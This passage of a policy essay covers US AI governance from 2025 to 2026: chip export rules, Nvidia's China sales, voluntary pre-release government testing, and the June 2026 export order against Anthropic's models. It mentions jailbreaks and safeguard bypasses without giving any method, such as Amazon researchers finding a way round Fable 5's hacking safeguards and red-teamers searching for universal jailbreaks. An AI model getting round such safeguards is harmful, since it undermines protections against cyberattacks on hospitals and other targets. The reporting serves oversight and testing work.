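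The evidence on biological risk has also changed. In April 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test reported that OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of its questions on laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. This does not overturn RAND's result, because answering questions is not the same as growing a virus, but RAND had tested much weaker models. The following month Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can apply such safeguards much more reliably to a hosted model than to one whose weights have been published.

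OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of its open model gpt-oss before releasing the weights in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version was still weaker than o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of open models that others had already published. Kapoor and colleagues had asked for this kind of test, but here the company that wanted to publish the model also ran the test, and the comparison with existing open models made gpt-oss look safer.

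The 2024 judgement that models added little cybersecurity risk should be reassessed. According to the Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq, the June 2026 order followed reports that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Those models were closed. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities, defenders will get them too, but attackers can use them immediately, while hospitals and small companies take months to install patches.

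The developers releasing open weights have also changed. In 2024 NTIA named seven as examples, and all but two or three were American. By 2026 many of the strongest open models came from China, and foreign users could still have downloaded those if the United States had required licences for its own. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, arguing that the United States needed a strong open ecosystem of its own. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that they asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Many of them sell chips, computing or services to people who run open models, so they had a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. Their argument about foreign supply is still stronger than the same argument was for encryption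 in 1996, when investigators had trouble finding foreign products that worked properly.

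## AI chip exports and the pull of commercial interests, 2022 to 2026

The document that took model weights off the control list in November 2026 also tightened the controls on AI chips. BIS has relied mainly on these chip controls to slow AI development in China since 2022. Chips are physical goods that officials can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Someone who steals a chip's design still needs a factory like TSMC's to make the chip.

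On 7 October 2022 BIS released a rule requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips, and the machines for making advanced chips, to China. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

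### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay below the 2023 limits. The H20 is much slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it good at running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 too. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

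Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the restrictions, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licences. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) quotes Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, who thought "some CEOs talked the president into it". Senator Todd Young, also a Republican, was less sure, because refusing to sell a second-rank chip might leave the market to Chinese companies. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

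In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. The arrangement raised legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. The government had required a licence because the chips were useful to the Chinese military, and the arrangement did nothing to make them less so.

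Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the government's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million. Nvidia said at the time that the government had not published any rule for collecting it. The Chinese government was now the obstacle to sales. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip, and the *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark had offended Chinese leaders.

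### The H200

In the autumn of 2025 Trump considered letting China buy a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick all advised against it, and Trump did not approve the sale. In December he instead allowed sales of the H200, which belongs to the previous generation, Hopper, but has about six times the performance of the H20.

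Officials had been debating whether a complete ban was speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips. The argument that seems to have won, described in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, was that selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell would slow those efforts and keep the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, publicly defended the decision, saying controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

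The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would deny such applications, but now it would consider them case by case. To qualify, a chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, below 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800 and a standard Blackwell chip about 36,000. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales to American users, and the exporter had to certify that they would not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. The application also had to list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

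The softer policy covered only chips exported from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. If Alibaba wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still apply a presumption of denial. Because of the export requirement, chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States before going on to China, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff when they arrived. Collecting the money as an import duty was probably easier to defend in court than taking a share of export revenue.

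Far fewer chips reached China than the United States had approved. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not delivered any. Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that China's planning agency had begun approving each purchase. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, although they and Alibaba together had permission to buy more than 400,000.

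Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000 H200s at about $27,000 each, a price Reuters reported in late 2025. Nvidia may not yet have counted the rest as sold. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government's share of that quarter's sales would have been about $600 million.

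### Promoting exports and asking for investment

While the administration argued about China, it was also trying to sell more AI technology to other countries. In July 2025 Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. The program invited groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office. The government can then support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The packages still need any export licences that the EAR require, so BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, may have to decide whether to license a sale that the department has selected for promotion.

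Trump had already agreed large AI deals with Gulf states during a visit in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates planned a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October that BIS had issued the first licences after the UAE made firm plans for matching investment, and that none of these chips were for G42, the Emirati company developing the campus. In November, Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

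In the arms trade, the buyer usually asks the seller to invest. A government that orders fighter jets often wants the manufacturer to build a factory or place contracts in its country, an arrangement known as an offset. In the Gulf deals, the United States asked the buyer to invest, and could do so because the UAE had plenty of money and few other places to buy such chips. Only the deals' security and reporting requirements address the risk that someone in Abu Dhabi will pass computing power to a Chinese company, since building a data centre in Texas does not reduce that risk.

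### Megaspeed and the split in the cabinet

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. In 2024, BIS began investigating whether Megaspeed had also sent chips to China illegally, which the company denies. BIS asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

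Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports that he had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials suspected of spying for China. China denied the allegation, and NPR had not verified it. The scandal drew attention to a months-long dispute inside the government.

On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that his department, State, Defense and the Trade Representative had long wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, but "Commerce has the pen" (Boston 25 News, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The committee that adds companies to the list decides by majority vote, so in theory State, Defense and Treasury could have outvoted Commerce and Energy. Bessent's complaint suggests that Commerce's control over preparing and publishing a listing mattered more than the votes.

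Axios reported that Trump had three times in 2026 authorised a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and that Lutnick had repeatedly stalled it. At a White House Situation Room meeting, Lutnick reportedly seemed to agree to act but said he needed to check with Trump. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*, which relays this account, adds that the government had not put any company on the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

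Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the remote-access rule, and BIS issued it in mid-November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that State also helped draft the new curbs. On 23 November, Commerce finally listed Megaspeed and six linked companies. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) noted that Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive the same day.

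### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule is mainly about renting chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent thousands of them in a foreign data centre. Chips going to such a centre need a licence if the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can each do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

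1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With standard Blackwell chips, the limit is about 333.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule had let companies export, as a small order without a licence, more than twice as much computing power. But 758 H100s are enough to train a capable model. They work half as fast on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent of that lower speed, they would need a little under four months to do the 3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek's figures imply for the model underlying R1, and more than ten years to train a model that takes 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore makes sense if BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training models like R1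 on rented chips, but it is very strict if BIS is worried only about the largest models.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites, because BIS adds up their chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes "linked data centers" as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Japan and 400 in Australia, each site is below the threshold. But if the two are linked, the total is about 14.2 million TPP and new chips for either site need a licence.

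The exporter has to ask the data centre's operator about its customers and their owners. If the operator will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The exporter may also have to ask about the customers' own clients because, according to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. The company behind a Chinese video app could rent thousands of chips to choose which clips to show, if the exporter reported it, but not to generate new clips.

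The rule separately requires licences for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips there will be diverted. A supplier selling to a Thai hospital needs a licence even if no Chinese company will use the hospital's computers. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, but their data centres must still obey the limit on serving Chinese customers.

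Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, so a centre may be able to keep its Chinese customers.

BIS also claims that an older control always required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, even remotely. It told companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. That month, Nvidia had already told data centres that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

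### Whether sales keep buyers dependent

Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips for training, which supports Lutnick's argument. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia, keeping the Huawei chips for running finished models. Switching is hard because engineers have spent years writing code for Nvidia's software. DeepSeek's founder told investors he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000, according to a leaked transcript that the company has not confirmed.

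That last figure points to a different cause of dependence, which is that Huawei cannot make enough chips. American controls on chipmaking machines help to maintain the shortage, while sales of H200s relieve it. Supporters of the sales could reply that every H200 in China also takes an order from Huawei, leaving it less money to improve its products, but Beijing can protect Huawei's orders by limiting imports. It did so by keeping hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong and barring state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

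Nvidia's defenders blame the American bans for this, and Chinese companies did work harder on their own chips after 2022. But China had already set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. In 2026 the United States was willing to sell, and the refusal came mostly from the Chinese government.

A seller has little leverage over a dependent buyer unless it can withhold something. An F-35 needs parts and new data files, but an H200 chip in Shenzhen can run for years without Nvidia's help. The United States can therefore only threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, and Trump has already weakened that threat. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported his suggestion that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

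The Gulf deals are better evidence for the dependence argument. The UAE has no chip industry like China's, and it accepted investment and security conditions to get American chips. But it made those promises while still waiting for most of the chips, so they are weak evidence of how much influence the United States will have once the chips are installed.

### Whether sellers capture the regulator

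Economists say a regulator is captured when it serves the industry it supervises instead of the public. Much in this record suggests capture. The government reversed itself on the H20 and then on the H200 after Huang lobbied for both. Commerce took two years to put Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, on the Entity List, and acted only after a scandal and a public rebuke from the Treasury Secretary. The revenue share and the tariff also gave the government a financial interest in the sales.

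Other parts of the record fit badly with capture. The same administration had restricted the H20, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars, and refused to let Blackwell chips go to China. A person familiar with BIS's investigation of Megaspeed denied that Nvidia had intervened. Exporters were also unhappy with BIS. In October 2025 the National Foreign Trade Council, a business lobby, complained that thousands of licence applications worth billions of dollars were piling up at Commerce, according to Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025).

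The Council's main target was the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It asked Trump to suspend the rule on 3 October, and Bessent announced a one-year suspension on 30 October. Bass, Berry & Sims' *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended For One Year Following U.S.-China* (2025) explains that the United States suspended the rule in exchange for China's suspension of its licensing system for rare earth exports, which suggests that trade diplomacy, rather than lobbying, led to the decision. Trade diplomacy could also explain the long freeze on the Entity List. The freeze covered more than 100 companies, including the memory-chip maker CXMT, which Nvidia had no obvious reason to protect.

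I think there is clearer evidence that Nvidia had unusual access to the president than that it had captured BIS. Trump announced the H200 decision himself, and BIS wrote the rule afterwards. Lobbying a president is also less secure than capturing an agency, because cabinet members can lobby him too. On the day the government released the remote-access rule, Trump was still saying that selling China the less advanced chips was "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

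The November rule is weaker evidence of the government's independence than it looks. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If she is right, the rule does not show whether the government would act against Nvidia's interests if the company had a lot to lose.

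The best evidence on Lutnick's role in the delays is probably in Commerce's files. Two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, have demanded that he preserve records of Nvidia's licences and related communications. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to a CBS report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

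## Government review before release, spring 2026

The chip rules govern who may buy the hardware used to train a model, but in April 2026 the US government had no working rule about who could use a finished model. Anthropic made that decision itself for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, which it announced on 7 April and offered only to selected organisations.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. The partners used the model over the internet, so Anthropic could choose its users one by one and cut any of them off.

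Mythos caused worry because it could find flaws, turn them into working attack tools, and link several of them into a complete break-in, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

### What the tests measured

The British government's AI Security Institute, which had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, had early access to Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety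 Institute* quotes the institute as saying that the best models of two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in 3 of 10 attempts this version also solved a second simulated network, which no model had solved before. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first attack could be luck, so solving the second network is better evidence of progress.

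The simulated networks had no security staff watching for intruders, so the scores do not show how Mythos would do against a large bank. But many real networks are poorly defended, as WannaCry showed in English hospitals.

### The government's say over access

In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. White House officials told the company they opposed the plan. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says they objected because they worried about security and because some feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new organisations without slowing the government's use of the model.

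The security concern had some basis. A small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026). Anthropic answered the concern about computing power by saying it was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Officials who raised that concern were acting partly as a customer protecting its own access, much as the H200 rule protects American buyers' orders.

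Anthropic did not need a licence to add an American company to its list, but it had reasons to listen to the government. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the two were in court. Other parts of the government wanted Mythos, which gave Anthropic a chance to repair the relationship.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, about twice the number officials had opposed adding five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the expansion to several weeks of work with the existing partners, the security industry and the US government, but does not mention whether officials removed any names. The officials' objection may have delayed the expansion, but it did not stop the programme from growing.

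### Testing by agreement

The US Commerce Department had been testing models for almost two years by spring 2026. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The office responsible is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

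NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released to the public. Developers often give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what the model can do for someone who bypasses them, rather than how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

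NIST expects the results to inform the government and to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no power to delay or stop a release. Testing in Britain is also voluntary, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. If either institute had found Mythos too dangerous even for the Glasswing partners, it could have warned Anthropic and its own government, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to give them access.

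### The May draft and the June order

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, with technology executives in attendance. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already on their way to Washington.

Most accounts give David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump who still had influence with him, the main role in stopping the order. Officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had indicated that he could accept it. The night before the planned signing, he began warning that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice and that later administrations might abuse it (The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post*). He also argued that companies were already cooperating and that a review would slow them down and help China. The *Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also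 called Trump. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk denied stopping the order.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* adds that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that a framework could not be put off forever. Trump agreed on the evening of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed Executive Order 14409 the next day without a ceremony.

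The signed order differs little from the draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces. The draft offered the government up to 90 days with a model before other organisations received it, and the signed order offers up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal place in the discussions. The draft told the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order names "the Secretary of Commerce, through the Director" of NIST.

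Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports a source's claim that Sacks also secured a voluntary framework, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. The May draft already included a voluntary framework and the same clause, word for word. The two men may have won these points earlier in the drafting, but Sacks's call on 21 May did not produce them. The delay gave developers a review up to 60 days shorter.

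### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up the review system.

The government first had to develop classified benchmarks, secret tests of how well a model can attack or defend computers. The Director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a covered frontier model. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it up to 30 days before the other trusted partners, under terms that protect the developer's trade secrets. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

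Under the order, the 30 days of government access end when the developer's partners get access to the model. Several news reports instead counted the 30 days back from public release. A developer that wants its partners to have a model on 1 September could give the government access on 2 August. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between partner access and public release, so a developer could keep a model restricted for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

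The following division of labour comes from the text that the White House published, including two related tasks from section 2.

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, Commerce through NIST |
| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA; others in the Defense Department as appropriate |
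| Examine a model for up to 30 days | "The Federal Government" | Nobody named |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer with "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |
| Help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models | CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director |
| Run a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |

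Commerce has the most experience testing unreleased models, but it only advises on the system's design, and the NSA Director does not have to consult it about the threshold. The order also does not specify which agency would examine a model or which would represent the government in choosing partners.

The order also has no procedure for settling disagreements between agencies, unlike the rules for dual-use licences and software flaws. If the NSA and CISA disagreed about whether a hospital chain should get early access to a model, their only way to settle it under the order would be to take the dispute to the White House.

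### Why Treasury has a leading role

CISA and NIST normally lead efforts to find and repair software flaws. The Treasury does not usually do this work, and a technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise it would bring.

Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that Bessent's interest began when banks warned him about the danger to critical systems, including the Federal Reserve network that they use to send each other money. Fedwire, one part of that network, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not take over all of its payments. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the big banks to discuss Mythos.

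Bessent also thought Cairncross was responding too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, Axios reported in June in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Businesses trusted Bessent, which gave him an advantage, and he could talk to Anthropic while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was publicly attacking the company.

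The Treasury's expertise explains its role only in relation to banks. It knows which payment systems matter most, which helps a clearinghouse decide what to repair first, but it has no similar knowledge of hospitals or power stations. Bessent's standing and persistence better explain the rest of the Treasury's role. Departments bargain over arms sales in a similar way. Bessent's victory was limited, because although the Treasury runs the clearinghouse and shares the design work, the order does not require the NSA Director to consult it about which models are covered.

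### Arguments over voluntary review

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) defended the draft when it seemed dead. They accepted that a 90-day review would delay companies that took part, but thought the security benefit was worth the delay. They argued that without a settled process, officials would still get access to models, but through private conversations and on different terms each time, and that after a serious attack the government would write harsh rules in a hurry. The quarrel over the Mythos customer list is a good example of this private bargaining.

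Voluntary review also suits a technology that changes quickly. The NSA can revise a benchmark without months of public rulemaking, while BIS's fixed computing threshold for model weights looked unreliable within days of publication. Rapid change also makes testing harder. Companies released six models in one three-month period, according to Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. A 30-day limit makes a backlog less likely but gives testers less time with each model.

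Critics on the other side see a licensing system without the usual legal safeguards. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. Companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Levi and colleagues add that these companies could be at a disadvantage for government contracts or for becoming trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worried that the NSA Director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

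The Mythos dispute partly supports this fear, since officials pressed Anthropic about its customers even though they had no licensing power. But the order sets no penalty for refusing a review, and a company that wants nothing from the government can refuse more easily than one that is suing the Pentagon and hoping to sell to other agencies.

Critics who find the order too weak complain mainly that it lets companies choose whether to take part. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked for mandatory testing. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The least careful of those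 companies would have the least reason to volunteer. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would also escape designation if it was poor at hacking.

The clause against mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to, because it covers only section 3 of the order, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

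## The export order against Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a limited group of organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using either model unless Anthropic obtained a licence. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

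Anthropic had given government officials a preview of the model before its release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

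### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA wanted export controls on Anthropic's models even before Fable came out. The list of organisations with access to Mythos had damaged officials' trust in the company. The administration had approved 111 new organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports suggested it was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

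After the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call already scheduled about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

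On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* gives a US official's account, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction and told him a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 pm. Amodei phoned back that night after realising he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

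Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign national in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual online portal, and that the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

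Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could not keep serving only Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that controls on foreign staff might shut out some researchers needed to fix the problem.

### How the models came back

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown talked to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, over the weekend, and the company sent engineers to Washington. The talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June, but the two sides were working on a deal again by Thursday. The US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, said Anthropic's changes were not good enough, and Anthropic then made more.

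On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under export controls. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards; officials could check a list of named organisations but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

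Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. The standard Anthropic had to meet is unclear. Journalists reported in mid-June that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, but many security experts think no current model can achieve this, so the officials presumably settled for less.

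### Where the accounts conflict

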